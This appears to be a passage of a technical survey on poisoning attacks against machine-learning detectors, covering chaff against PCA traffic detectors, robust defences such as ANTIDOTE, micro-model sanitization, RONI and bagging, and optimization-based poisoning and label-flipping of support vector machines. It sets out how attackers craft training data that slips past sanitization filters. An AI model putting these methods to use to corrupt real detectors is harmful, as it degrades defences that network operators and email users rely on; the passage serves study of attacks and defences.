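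They tested four schedules, in which traffic on the attacked links grew by 1, 2, 5 or 15 percent a week. At 15 percent, the detector missed more than 70 percent of floods after three weeks. At 5 percent, it missed half after three weeks, and at 2 percent it missed more than half after ten. In the three slower schedules, it discarded only about 5 percent of the chaff each week. In the fastest, it discarded much more at first, but only about 5 percent after a month.

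Rubinstein and colleagues wrote that the gradual method needed far less chaff than a one-week attack, which had to raise traffic by about 18 percent to make the detector miss half the floods. Their growth rates suggest a smaller reduction. Three weeks of 5 percent weekly growth leave traffic about 16 percent above its starting level, and ten weeks of 2 percent weekly growth leave it 22 percent above. The comparison is loose because the one-week figure comes from real traffic and the multi-week figures come from artificial traffic. The attacker benefits mainly because no single week shows a large increase, which matters if the operator compares each week only with the one before.

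### Estimates that resist extreme values

PCA is easy to poison because it finds the direction with the greatest variance, and a few extreme measurements can raise the variance enormously. Statisticians had long studied alternatives that limit the effect of such measurements.

If seven measurements of a link's volume are 96, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102 and 104 Mbit/s, their mean and their median, the middle value, are both 100. Replacing the largest with 1,000 raises the mean to 228, and replacing it with a million raises the mean to more than 140,000. The median stays at 100 in both cases.

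The same problem arises when measuring spread. The standard deviation squares each distance from the mean, so one distant value can dominate it. The median absolute deviation (MAD) uses medians instead. It takes the distance of each value from the median, then the median of those distances:

MAD = median of |xᵢ − median(x)|.

Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it agree with the standard deviation for normally distributed data. The four estimates respond very differently to the replaced measurement:

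| Estimate | Original data | One value changed to 1,000 | Breakdown point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 100 | 228 | 0% |
| Median | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Standard deviation | 2.6 | 340 | 0% |
| Scaled MAD | 3.0 | 3.0 | 50% |

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the data that an attacker must control to move an estimate arbitrarily far. It is effectively zero for the mean and the standard deviation, because a single value is enough however large the data set. The median and the MAD have a breakdown point of 50 percent, the highest possible for a reasonable estimate, since beyond that the bad data outnumber the good.

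A related property, bounded influence, limits how far a single point can move an estimate. A new value shifts the mean in proportion to its distance from the mean, as in PAYL's updates, so the shift has no limit. But even a very large value can shift the median only part of the way to the next measurement in sorted order.

An attacker can still shift an estimate that has a high breakdown point. If the attacker replaces the three lowest of the seven measurements with huge values, the median moves from 100 to 104. It cannot move farther, because four genuine measurements remain, but a shift within the range of normal data may be all the attacker needs.

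### ANTIDOTE's two parts

ANTIDOTE, the replacement detector, still describes normal traffic with a few components and raises an alarm when the residual is large. It differs in how it finds the components and sets the threshold.

For the components, Rubinstein and colleagues used PCA-GRID, an algorithm that Croux and colleagues had published in 2007. It looks for the direction in which the data have the largest MAD rather than the largest variance. No efficient exact method exists for this, so the algorithm searches step by step:

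1. It centers the data on the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the measurements.
2. It starts with a trial direction and pairs it with the axis of one link. It tries a series of angles between the two, computes the MAD of the data along each, and keeps the best.
3. It repeats this with every other link's axis, then goes through all the axes again with a narrower range of angles.
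4. It removes the variation along the direction it has found and starts again, until it has as many components as it needs.

As Nelson emphasizes, PCA-GRID's robustness comes from the MAD. The grid of angles is only a way to approximate the answer. Methods that search for directions in this way have the same breakdown point as their measure of spread, so the ideal version of PCA-GRID has a breakdown point of 50 percent. Of the robust methods the group tried, PCA-GRID withstood their attacks best.

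The second part of ANTIDOTE is a new threshold. The Q-statistic is based on a normal distribution, but PCA-GRID's residuals had longer tails, meaning that unusually large values were more common. The Q-statistic set the threshold far too low for these residuals and would have flagged too much normal traffic. ANTIDOTE instead fits a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off more slowly, to the squared lengths of the residuals. It estimates the center with the median and the spread with the MAD, so a few extreme residuals cannot raise the threshold much.

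For a target false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, this puts the threshold at the median plus about nine times the MAD. A normal distribution fitted the same way would put it at the median plus about 4.6 times the MAD.

### Performance with and without chaff

On clean data, ANTIDOTE performed almost as well as the PCA detector. It did better with as little as 5 percent chaff from the local attacker, and its lead grew as the chaff increased. At each level of this chaff, it missed about half as many floods as the PCA detector. At 10 percent chaff, that would be a miss rate of about 14 percent, still nearly four times the PCA detector's rate without poisoning.

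With 10 percent chaff, ANTIDOTE did better than PCA on most of the 144 routes, and both detectors were nearly perfect on the few where PCA did better, so the average did not hide serious failures on individual routes. The routes between Chicago and Los Angeles were also no longer especially vulnerable, because PCA-GRID's components did not line up with them.

ANTIDOTE did especially well against the boiling frog attack. At growth rates of 1 and 2 percent a week, it still missed fewer than 20 percent of floods after ten weeks. At 5 and 15 percent, the miss rate rose for a few weeks and then fell. As the chaff grew, ANTIDOTE discarded more of it as abnormal before retraining, whereas the PCA detector had learned to classify it as normal. An attacker who raises the chaff quickly therefore has only a few weeks to launch the flood.

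### Chaff designed for the robust detector

In the one-week tests, the global attacker's chaff was the most effective of the three kinds against PCA and the least effective against ANTIDOTE. Nelson explained that the attacker had optimized it for PCA. The experiments show that ANTIDOTE resists chaff designed for PCA, but not how well it would resist an attacker who knew it used PCA-GRID. Nelson left the worst-case attack as an open question, though he thought it unlikely that any strategy could completely degrade a detector based on robust estimators.

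The uninformed attacker's chaff remained effective against ANTIDOTE, which hints at what such an attack might look like. This attacker adds a constant amount of traffic to roughly half the intervals, and Nelson noted that this makes it hard to tell the original traffic from the shifted traffic.

The MAD is the median distance of the measurements from their own median, so an attacker must alter about half of them to inflate it greatly. Suppose a link normally carries about 100 Mbit/s and the attacker adds 200 Mbit/s in 40 percent of the intervals. The median stays near 100 Mbit/s and most measurements are close to it, so the MAD barely changes. If the attacker adds the same amount in half the intervals, the median can fall midway between the two groups. Every measurement is then about 100 Mbit/s from the median, and the MAD rises to about 100 Mbit/s.

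The 50 percent breakdown point therefore offers less protection than it seems to. The guarantee holds only if the attacker corrupts fewer than half of the intervals, but an attacker at the entry site can add chaff in every interval of the week. If he varies the amount widely enough, he can make the MAD along his route as large as he likes, provided he can send enough traffic unnoticed.

Robust estimation still forces the attacker to use more chaff. An attacker can add an average of 10 Mbit/s in bursts of 1,000 Mbit/s during 1 percent of the intervals, which gives the chaff a standard deviation of about 100 Mbit/s. Such rare bursts have almost no effect on the MAD. To change it substantially, the attacker has to spread the chaff over about half the intervals, at 20 Mbit/s each, which reduces the chaff's standard deviation to 10 Mbit/s. Unlike Kloft and Laskov's analysis of the self-updating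 mean, the ANTIDOTE experiments do not provide a formula for how much chaff an attacker needs.

The experiments also covered only part of what an attacker might do. Except in the unrealistic case of a global attacker, all the chaff entered at a single site, and Nelson expected attacks from several sites to be more powerful. The group had planned to look for chaff that causes false alarms, but their main tests concerned missed floods. The long-term results came from artificial data without drift, so a provider that switched to ANTIDOTE would still have had to check how well it handled months of real, changing traffic.

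Other researchers tried to make the original detector more reliable on ordinary traffic. In *Applying PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2009), Brauckhoff, Salamatian and May showed that the detector was unstable partly because it ignored how traffic at one moment relates to traffic at the next, and they proposed a method that accounts for this. Nelson pointed out that the new method still needed to be tested for resistance to poisoning.

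## Cleaning training data and letting several models vote

Robust statistics limit how far bad data can move a model. Sanitization removes suspected attacks from the training data before the final model is trained on it. Sanitizing an anomaly detector's training data seems circular, since an operator who could already pick out the attacks would hardly need the detector.

Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons* (2008), used timing to find attacks in training data. In a recording that covers several weeks, a given attack usually appears in only a few short stretches. A worm outbreak, for example, fades as administrators patch or disconnect the infected machines. A detector trained on a stretch without the attack should flag it as abnormal, even if a detector trained on the whole recording would not.

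### Micro-models and the voting threshold

The method works with any detector that can label a packet as normal or abnormal:

1. It divides the recording into slices of a few hours and trains a separate copy of the detector, called a micro-model, on each slice.
2. Every micro-model then labels every packet in the training data, with *L* = 0 for normal and *L* = 1 for abnormal.
3. Each packet gets a score, which is the weighted share of micro-models that labeled it abnormal:

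SCORE = (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_N·L_N) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N).

4. Packets that score above a threshold *V* leave the training data, and the detector trains its final model on the rest. The removed packets train a second, "abnormal" model.

The weights can all be equal, or each can be the number of packets in the slice, which worked slightly better. Cretu and colleagues applied the vote to a second recording rather than the one that trained the micro-models, so an operator can store the much smaller micro-models instead of the first recording.

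Suppose an attack appears in a share N_p of the slices. The micro-models from those slices may accept it, and if all the others flag it, its score with equal weights is 1 − N_p. The vote removes it only if that score exceeds *V*, which is the same as

1 − V > N_p.

For example, 500 hours of traffic in 5-hour slices gives 100 micro-models. With *V* at 0.35, an attack confined to two slices scores 0.98 and is removed, while one repeated in 70 slices scores 0.30 and stays in the training data. To keep an attack in the training data, the attacker has to repeat it in at least 65 slices.

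Lowering *V* to 0.15 would raise this to 85 slices, but it would also remove more legitimate traffic, because the vote cannot distinguish a rare attack from a rare but harmless request. Five hundred hours is about three weeks, so an unusual file that people upload only on Monday mornings might appear in three slices, score 0.97 and cause false alarms every Monday. In their 2007 workshop paper *Data Sanitization*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues acknowledged that removing rare legitimate events might increase false positives. They also argued that some irregular content, such as the random part of a web cookie, contains no useful information about normal traffic.

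Choosing the slice length involves a similar compromise. Short slices confine an attack to a smaller share of the micro-models, but each micro-model is then trained on less normal traffic. Three-hour slices worked best in the tests.

### Results on ordinary dirty traffic

Cretu and colleagues tested the method with Anagram and PAYL on 500 hours of traffic from three hosts. They used the first 300 hours to train 100 micro-models, the next 100 to train the sanitized model, and the last 100 for testing. The traffic contained four kinds of real attack on phpBB, a web forum program.

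| Detector and host | Attacks detected, before → after sanitization | False positives, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anagram, www1 | 0% → 100% | 0.07% → 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% → 100% | 0.01% → 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% → 100% | 0.04% → 0.10% |
| PAYL, www1 | 0% → 77% | 0.84% → 6.64% |
| PAYL, www | 40% → 61% | 6.02% → 10.43% |
| PAYL, lists | 64% → 87% | 64.14% → 2.40% |

They reported a five-fold increase in the average detection rate, which matches the six results' averages of about 17 percent before sanitization and 87 percent after. Most of the increase came from Anagram, which had missed every attack before sanitization because it had learned them as normal. PAYL's average rose from 35 to 75 percent. It still missed attacks whose byte frequencies resembled the site's normal traffic, which cleaner training data cannot correct.

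Cretu and colleagues also tried giving Anagram signatures of known attacks instead of using the vote, much as Anagram's designers had done. The signatures came from Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system. With them, Anagram detected only 17 to 20 percent of the attacks, far fewer than with the vote, which used no signatures.

The false positive rates are easier to judge as counts. The test traffic for www1 contained about 775,000 packets, of which 99 were attacks. At a false positive rate of 0.10 percent, Anagram would raise about 775 false alarms in 100 hours, or about eight an hour. PAYL would raise more than 51,000. PAYL improved on the lists host because sanitization removed its model for 161-byte packets, which had raised many false alarms, and PAYL used the model for 178-byte packets instead.

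Cretu and colleagues chose the slice length and threshold that gave the best results on these attacks. An operator who didn't know which attacks to expect could not tune them this way. In another test, they added Code Red and three other worms to the traffic, and the sanitized detectors recognized every copy. But each worm appeared in only a small fraction of the slices, so this was still a test of ordinary contamination, not of an attacker trying to defeat the vote.

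### An attacker who appears in every slice

To simulate such an attacker, Cretu and colleagues put one of the phpBB attacks into every slice and into the second recording. With *V* at 0.35, Anagram's detection rate on the three hosts fell from 100 percent to between 29 and 38 percent.

This attack requires very little traffic. Anagram learns every string in a packet after seeing it once, and the vote counts slices rather than packets, so the attacker needs only one packet per slice. If the votes are weighted, he can use fewer slices by choosing the busiest ones. At a threshold of 0.35 with unweighted votes, he needs about 65 packets spread over 300 hours, plus at least one in the second recording. At its rate during the test, www1 would have received about 2.3 million packets in those 300 hours. By comparison, an attacker needed 5 to 15 percent of the traffic against the self-updating mean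 that Kloft and Laskov studied.

Poisoning with one attack also hid others, probably because the attacks shared many strings. When Cretu and colleagues poisoned each host with each of the four attacks in turn, the average detection rate fell to between 45 and 52 percent. It would have been 75 percent if each attack had hidden only itself.

A polymorphic attack, which changes with each copy, is easier to remove from training data. Cretu and colleagues generated 2,100 samples with CLET, a tool that disguises attack code differently in each copy. They put 20 into each slice and 100 into the second recording. Every micro-model flagged all 100, because on average 82 percent of their strings were new to it, and the final model performed as it would have without the samples. Polymorphism helps a worm evade signatures, but here it kept the micro-models from learning to accept the attack. However,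 the samples contained only disguised attack code. A complete exploit would also contain invariants, parts that stay the same in every copy, and every micro-model could learn to accept those.

### Help from other sites and from an instrumented server

An attack that saturates one site's training data may still be rare at another, so Cretu and colleagues proposed that sites share their abnormal models. Sites would not share their normal models, because normal traffic differs too much from site to site.

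The simplest way to use another site's abnormal model is to delete its strings from the local normal model. In the tests, this restored Anagram's detection rate to 100 percent on all three hosts, but it roughly doubled or tripled the false positives because some strings that were abnormal at one site were ordinary at another. Another method is to remove training packets that resemble the other site's abnormal traffic and then retrain the local model. This also restored full detection and kept false positives between 0.10 and 0.26 percent, but it took between 11 and 33 minutes, compared with less than half a minute for deleting strings.

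These tests assumed that the attacker had poisoned only one of the three hosts and that the other two had caught the attack. An attacker who targeted all the collaborating sites at once could still succeed, though that would take more work. Sharing also gives a dishonest member a new way to cause harm. If a site put ordinary requests into its abnormal model, the others would delete them from their own models and raise alarms on legitimate traffic, much as in an allergy attack. Cretu and colleagues recognized this danger but left defenses against it for later work.

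They proposed handling false positives with a shadow server, a copy of the protected server that runs a monitor similar to TaintCheck. The detector sends only suspicious packets there. A false alarm then delays a legitimate request instead of blocking it or taking up an administrator's time.

The delay depends on the false positive rate. STEM, one of the monitoring systems they considered, makes a web server about 44 times slower. If a share *f* of legitimate requests goes to the shadow server, the average request takes

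1 + 43·f

times as long as usual. For Anagram on www1, with *f* at 0.10 percent, this is an increase of 4.3 percent. For PAYL, with 6.64 percent, requests take almost four times as long. These are estimates from published slowdowns, not measurements of a working system. The shadow server also has to stay synchronized with the real one, and it recognizes only certain kinds of attack.

The server does not solve the poisoning problem by itself, because it never receives packets that the detector has learned to accept. In the 2010 thesis *Towards Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection Sensors*, Ciocarlie (the Cretu of the earlier papers) suggested also sending it a random sample of the training packets. This could expose an attacker who sends a great many packets, but it would do little against one who sends a single packet per slice. If the server checked one packet in a thousand, it would have only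 about a 10 percent chance of seeing any of 100 attack packets.

To counter better-informed attackers, Ciocarlie recommended checking the packets the models were least certain about. This might catch an attack that 65 micro-models accept and 35 reject. If the attack is in every slice, however, all the micro-models accept it, so there is no disagreement to investigate. Ciocarlie left both ideas for future work.

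### A version that tunes and updates itself

The 2008 method still needed someone to choose the slice length and the threshold. In 2009, Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues automated both choices.

The later thesis describes how. The system measures how quickly new strings appear in the traffic and ends a slice once that rate has leveled off. For two of the hosts, the slices averaged about 2 hours and 20 minutes. To choose *V*, it considers the packets that at least some micro-models flagged and calculates the share p(V) that each threshold would keep. It then picks the threshold that makes

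p(V) − V

as large as possible, so that a low threshold still keeps most of the disputed packets. This gave 0.35 for www1 and 0.02 for lists.

Automatic tuning reduced accuracy only slightly. On www1, detection fell from 100 to 92.9 percent and false positives rose from 0.10 to 0.16 percent. On lists, the results matched those with hand-picked settings. Ciocarlie also tried excluding requests that the server answered with an error page, which reduced false alarms in one test from 181 to 120.

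The system updates itself by adding new micro-models and retiring the oldest. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues found that the updated models outperformed fixed ones as traffic changed. But updating also lets an attacker start poisoning the training data after the detector is running. With 300 hours of micro-models and a threshold of 0.35, sending one packet per slice for about eight days would be enough to win the vote, even if all earlier traffic was clean.

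### Rejecting samples that reduce accuracy

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, who poisoned SpamBayes with whole dictionaries, proposed a different test for training data in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). The test, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures how training on a message affects the filter and ignores what the message looks like.

For each candidate message, RONI draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages from the existing pool. It trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate, then compares their mistakes on the test messages. It repeats this five times with new draws and rejects the candidate if adding it causes too many extra mistakes on average.

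Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven kinds of dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Adding a dictionary attack message made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, out of about 25 in each test set. The most harmful ordinary spam message increased the number misclassified by 4.4. A cutoff between these two numbers caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam.

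The experiment was small, and Nelson and colleagues called it preliminary. The gap between 4.4 and 6.8 is fairly narrow. With only 20 training messages, even ordinary spam can change the filter considerably. The method also depends on a mostly clean pool. If 5 percent of the pool were already dictionary messages, 64 percent of the 20-message samples would contain at least one, and adding another would probably do less visible harm.

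RONI failed against the targeted attack because the test set doesn't contain the future email that the attacker wants to block. RONI would also miss red herrings if the worm samples in the test set contained the same spurious features as the candidate.

### Bagging

Bagging, a standard machine-learning technique, also combines the votes of several models. Each model trains on a random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. Biggio, Corona and colleagues argued in *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks* (2011) that poisoned samples are a kind of outlier and that bagging could reduce their influence. They tested bagging on a widely used spam filter and a web intrusion detection system, and described their preliminary results as very promising.

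Ordinary bagging does not confine an attack the way time slices do. If each model draws, with replacement, as many items as the full data set contains, an item has a 63 percent chance of being in a given model's sample. A single poisoned packet would therefore reach most of the models, and one copy is enough to poison a detector like Anagram. Bagging is more useful when a sample's effect depends on how often it appears, since the number of copies varies from model to model.

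Biggio and colleagues noted that bagging resists outliers especially well if it draws the most unusual items less often. If it drew a suspicious packet at a fifth of the normal rate, the packet would appear in the training sets of only about 18 percent of the models. This weighting requires a way to recognize suspicious items, so the attacker's best response is to make his samples look ordinary.

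### Attacks designed to pass the filter

By 2018, researchers had developed poisoning attacks that used optimization to find the most damaging training samples. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (February 2018), Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues proposed removing such samples as outliers. Their detector compared each new sample with a smaller set of trusted data.

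In November, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, showed what happened when the attacker planned for the filter. They credited Cretu and colleagues with introducing the term "data sanitization" to machine learning, but they attacked filters that examine all the data together and ignore time. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. They tested five filters, each of which removed the most suspicious 5 percent of each class:

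- The first removed points far from the center of their class.
- The second measured that distance only along the line between the two class centers.
- The third trained a classifier on all the data and removed the points it fitted worst.
- The fourth found the main directions of variation, as the PCA traffic detector did, and removed points that lay far outside them.
- The fifth removed points far from their fifth-nearest neighbor.

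Earlier poisoning attacks could not get past these filters, but Koh and colleagues succeeded, partly by placing many poisoned points close together. A point with five near-identical neighbors doesn't look isolated, however far the group is from everything else. A tight group can also turn one of the main directions of variation toward itself, as chaff did on the Abilene network, and it makes the classifier more likely to fit the group.

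Koh and colleagues proved that if an attacker can produce a particular linear classifier with any set of points inside a fixed filter's limits, he can produce the same one with copies of just two points, one in each class. The proof requires the limits to form a convex region, so that any point between two acceptable points is also acceptable. An operator could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker could vary the copies slightly.

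Clustering the poisoned points doesn't help them pass the two filters based on class centers, because 3 percent of the data cannot move the centers far. Koh and colleagues treated these filters' limits as constraints and searched for the most damaging points that satisfied them. In two of their three attacks, they first chose a "decoy" classifier that made many mistakes on test data but still fitted the clean training data fairly well, then looked for poisoned points that would lead the learner toward it. Those points fit the decoy well, so the filter that removes badly fitted points tends to keep them.

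With 3 percent poisoned data, the results varied greatly between data sets:

| Data set | Error without poisoning | Error after the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enron email, spam or legitimate | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 12% | 29% |
| Photographs, dog or fish | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten digits, 1 or 7 | 0.7% | little change |

For Enron, 3 percent was about 124 messages. Each figure is for whichever of the five filters limited the damage most, so choosing another would not have helped. The fastest attack took 27 seconds to raise the error on Enron to 17 percent.

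The digit data set was hard to poison because the two filters based on class centers were enough to prevent serious damage at low levels of poisoning, as the same three researchers had proved in 2017. Koh and colleagues suspected that the email and review data were more vulnerable because they had many more features and their classes were harder to separate, but they left the question open.

The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's method. When the defender trained the classifier slightly differently than the attacker expected, the attacks still worked against four of the filters. Only the filter that removed badly fitted points became much more effective.

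Koh and colleagues did not test micro-model voting, so their results do not directly show how well it would work. But they exploited the same weakness that Cretu and colleagues had found ten years earlier, when one repeated attack packet came to look normal. Filtering out unusual data relies on bad samples being scattered or rare, and an attacker can make them clustered and common.

Trusted data can help because clustering poisoned points together does not bring them closer to trusted samples. But it is expensive to collect, and Koh and colleagues pointed out that a defender with enough of it could train on it alone. They considered provable security the best goal and pointed to new robust estimators that work with many features. Later researchers returned to voting, training neural networks on separate parts of the data and proving how many poisoned samples the vote could tolerate.

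## Poisoning support vector machines by optimization

Koh and colleagues used optimization to compute poisoned points against a support vector machine (SVM). Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had attacked SVMs this way six years earlier, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. The method suits SVMs because the trained model is the solution of a well-understood mathematical problem, so an attacker can calculate how that solution changes when a single training sample moves.

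### Margin, hinge loss and support vectors

An SVM separates two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. It gives each sample x a score,

f(x) = w·x + b,

and assigns the class by the sign of the score. The boundary lies where the score is zero. Many boundaries may separate the training samples, and the SVM picks the one with the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training sample. Real classes often overlap, so the usual version lets some samples violate the margin at a price. That price is the hinge loss,

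max(0, 1 − y·f(x)).

A sample with y = +1 and a score of 2 costs nothing. With a score of 0.4 it is on the correct side but too close to the boundary, and costs 0.6. With a score of −1.5 it is on the wrong side and costs 2.5. Training minimizes

½‖w‖² + C · (the sum of the hinge losses).

A small ‖w‖ means a wide margin. The regularization constant *C* sets how much a violation matters compared with the width of the margin.

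Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, describe a property of the solution that matters for the attack. The vector w is a weighted sum of the training samples, Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, in which each weight αᵢ lies between 0 and *C* and the sum of all αᵢyᵢ is zero. The samples fall into three groups:

- Reserve points lie beyond the margin on the correct side. Their weight is 0, so deleting one changes nothing.
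- Margin support vectors lie exactly on the margin, with weights between 0 and *C*.
- Error vectors violate the margin, and their weight is *C*.

The SVM can also draw curved boundaries by replacing the products between samples with a kernel, a function K(xᵢ, x) that measures how similar two samples are. The score becomes Σ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b. The linear kernel is the ordinary product. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²), is close to 1 for nearby samples and close to 0 for distant ones.

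A mislabelled sample usually becomes an error vector. Its weight cannot exceed *C*, but with a linear kernel its contribution to w also depends on its position. Suppose there is a single feature, with five negative samples at −1, five positive samples at +1, and *C* = 1. The boundary is at 0. An attacker adds one sample labelled negative at position *a*. If *a* is 8 or less, the sample incurs a loss but the boundary stays at 0. Beyond 8, the boundary moves to the right. It reaches +1 when *a* is 8.5, and for any larger *a* the SVM misclassifies all five positive samples. The attacker therefore has to find a position where the mislabelled sample does damage.

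### An attacker's problem wrapped around the learner's

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov stated the task as a problem with two levels. The attacker fixes a wrong label y_c in advance and draws a validation set, which stands in for the data that the SVM will later classify. At the outer level he chooses the sample x_c that maximizes the total hinge loss on the validation set,

L(x_c) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ·f(xₖ)).

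At the inner level, the learner trains f on the original data plus (x_c, y_c) by minimizing its own loss. Each position the attacker considers for x_c leads to a different f.

The attacker uses the hinge loss because the number of errors changes in jumps and so gives no useful gradient. Even with the hinge loss, testing positions one by one is impractical for samples with many features. For a 784-pixel image, the attacker would have to retrain the SVM 784 times, changing one pixel each time, to find the direction of a single step.

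The optimality conditions of the SVM, known as the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, make most of this work unnecessary. They require every margin support vector to stay exactly on the margin. If the attacker moves x_c slightly, the weights of the margin support vectors and the offset *b* must therefore change by just enough to keep them there. Write Qᵢⱼ for yᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) and Δ for a small change. For each margin support vector *i*,

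Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ·Δαⱼ + yᵢ·Δb + α_c·ΔQ_ic = 0,

and because the weighted labels must still sum to zero,

Σⱼ yⱼ·Δαⱼ = 0.

Both sums run over the margin support vectors. The kernel gives ΔQ_ic directly, which leaves the Δαⱼ and Δb as unknowns. Twelve margin support vectors give 13 linear equations in 13 unknowns. Solving them predicts the retrained SVM, and the change in the validation loss follows:

ΔL = −Σₖ (Σⱼ Qₖⱼ·Δαⱼ + yₖ·Δb + α_c·ΔQ_kc).

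Here *k* runs over the validation samples with nonzero loss. (The final formula in both the 2012 paper and the 2014 chapter lacks the minus sign.) The last term is the attack sample's direct effect on a validation sample, and the other two describe how the rest of the SVM adjusts.

These equations depend on the attack sample's position only through the kernel, so the method works with any differentiable kernel. It also moves the sample in the input space, by changing features such as pixel values or byte counts. Kloft and Laskov's method could not do this for nonlinear detectors.

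The full procedure is a gradient ascent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction where the loss grows fastest:

1. The attacker trains an SVM on the training data.
2. He copies a sample from one class and gives it the label of the other. This label never changes.
3. He adds the sample to the training data and updates the SVM, using an incremental method that avoids training from scratch.
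4. He computes the gradient of the validation loss and moves the sample a small, fixed distance along it.
5. If a feature has left its permitted range, he moves the sample back to the edge of that range.
6. He repeats steps 3 to 5 until the loss hardly increases.

The steps must be small because the equations hold only while no sample passes from one of the three groups to another. If the attack starts from a sample that the SVM can easily fit, that sample may become a reserve point, whose weight is zero, and the ascent stops. The ascent can also stall where the loss is flat. In the example with one feature, the loss does not change until *a* passes 8, so an attacker who started at +1 and followed the slope would never move.

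### Two clouds of points and three pairs of digits

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov first tried the attack on artificial data with two features, so they could map the loss for every position of the attack sample and see whether the ascent found a peak. The two classes were round clouds centered 3 units apart, each with 25 training samples and 500 validation samples. With a linear kernel, the loss kept growing with distance, as in the example above, and the sample stopped at a corner of the box the researchers had set as its limit. With an RBF kernel, whose values never exceed 1, the ascent ended at a peak inside the box. That peak also had the highest classification error on the map.

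The main experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a linear SVM with *C* = 1. The SVM had to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. For each pair, the researchers randomly drew 100 training images and 500 validation images, and measured the error on MNIST's separate test images. Each attack began with one randomly chosen image with the wrong label, which gave an error between 2 and 5 percent. Optimizing that image raised the error to between 15 and 20 percent.

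The 2014 chapter by Biggio, Corona and colleagues reports that each single-image result was the best of five runs from different starting images, which the original paper leaves out. In a second experiment, they added several images one after another, without restarts, and averaged the results over many random training sets. The attacker then needed 4 to 6 percent of the training data to reach the same 15 to 20 percent error, and the results varied a lot from run to run.

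Restarts are a fair part of the attack, because an attacker who can simulate the learner can run them too and submit only the best image. But the averages are a better guide to what the method usually achieves. The training sets were also tiny, with fewer images than pixels, which gives each image unusual influence. Their size doesn't fully explain the damage, since Koh and colleagues later damaged a linear SVM trained on thousands of emails just as badly.

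The attack images looked like blurred digits. One began as a 7 labelled as a 1, and its lower stroke straightened until it resembled a 1. Another, a 9 labelled as an 8, became rounder at the bottom. A person checking the labels might accept some of them.

### What the attacker has to know and control

The attacker in these experiments knew the training samples, the features and the learning algorithm, and could therefore compute the trained SVM. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov conceded that knowing the training data is generally unrealistic, and suggested that an attacker could collect similar data instead. The 2014 chapter gives the example of an attacker who records network packets and trains a substitute SVM on them, but leaves testing this to later work.

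Biggio, Corona and colleagues describe the result as a worst-case analysis, which measures the highest error an attacker can cause. The term is slightly too strong, because gradient ascent finds a local peak and the attacker placed his samples one at a time rather than planning them together. Someone with the same knowledge and a better search could do more damage.

The attacker also had to control the label of the injected sample, which the original paper calls an important practical limitation. An attacker can send any message to a spam filter that learns from its users' judgments, but the users decide whether it is spam. The assumption better fits detectors trained on data from honeypots and public malware collections, which Biggio, Nelson and Laskov point to as places where an attacker can contribute samples. If a detector treats everything from a honeypot as malicious, the attacker can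 easily obtain one kind of wrong label, "malicious" on a harmless sample, as in an allergy attack.

### Flipping labels and leaving the samples alone

Some attackers can change labels but not the samples. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a spam filter that learns from the feedback of many users. A spammer can open an account and label his own mail as legitimate. Another example is PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that prompted users to confirm its decisions.

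Biggio, Nelson and Laskov studied label-flipping attacks in 2011, in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Noise*, using rules of thumb to choose the labels. A year later, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert treated the choice as a two-level optimization problem, in which the attacker flips a limited number of labels to make the retrained SVM commit as many errors as possible. Choosing which labels to flip is harder than choosing where to move a point, because labels cannot change gradually and the effect of one flip depends on the others. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried to check them all on a 12-core workstation and stopped after a month without finishing.

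The ALFA algorithm looks for labels that the original SVM fits badly but a new SVM can fit well. It lists every training sample twice, once with each label, and splits a total weight of 1 between the two copies. It then alternates between training an SVM on the weighted samples and shifting the weights, within the attacker's budget, toward the labels that best meet this aim. The procedure usually converged after 5 to 10 rounds, in about three seconds for 300 samples. Finally, it flips the labels of the samples whose wrongly labeled copies have the most weight.

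Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared ALFA with three simpler strategies, which flipped labels at random, nearest the boundary first, or furthest from it first. They flipped 20 of 100 training labels in two artificial data sets, one with a straight boundary between the classes and one with a parabolic boundary. The error rates on 800 test samples were:

| Boundary in the data, and kernel | No flips | Random | Nearest | Furthest | ALFA |
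| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight, linear | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Straight, RBF | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Parabolic, linear | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Parabolic, RBF | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

Random mistakes did little harm even at 20 percent, so an SVM that copes well with careless labelling may still be easy to sabotage.

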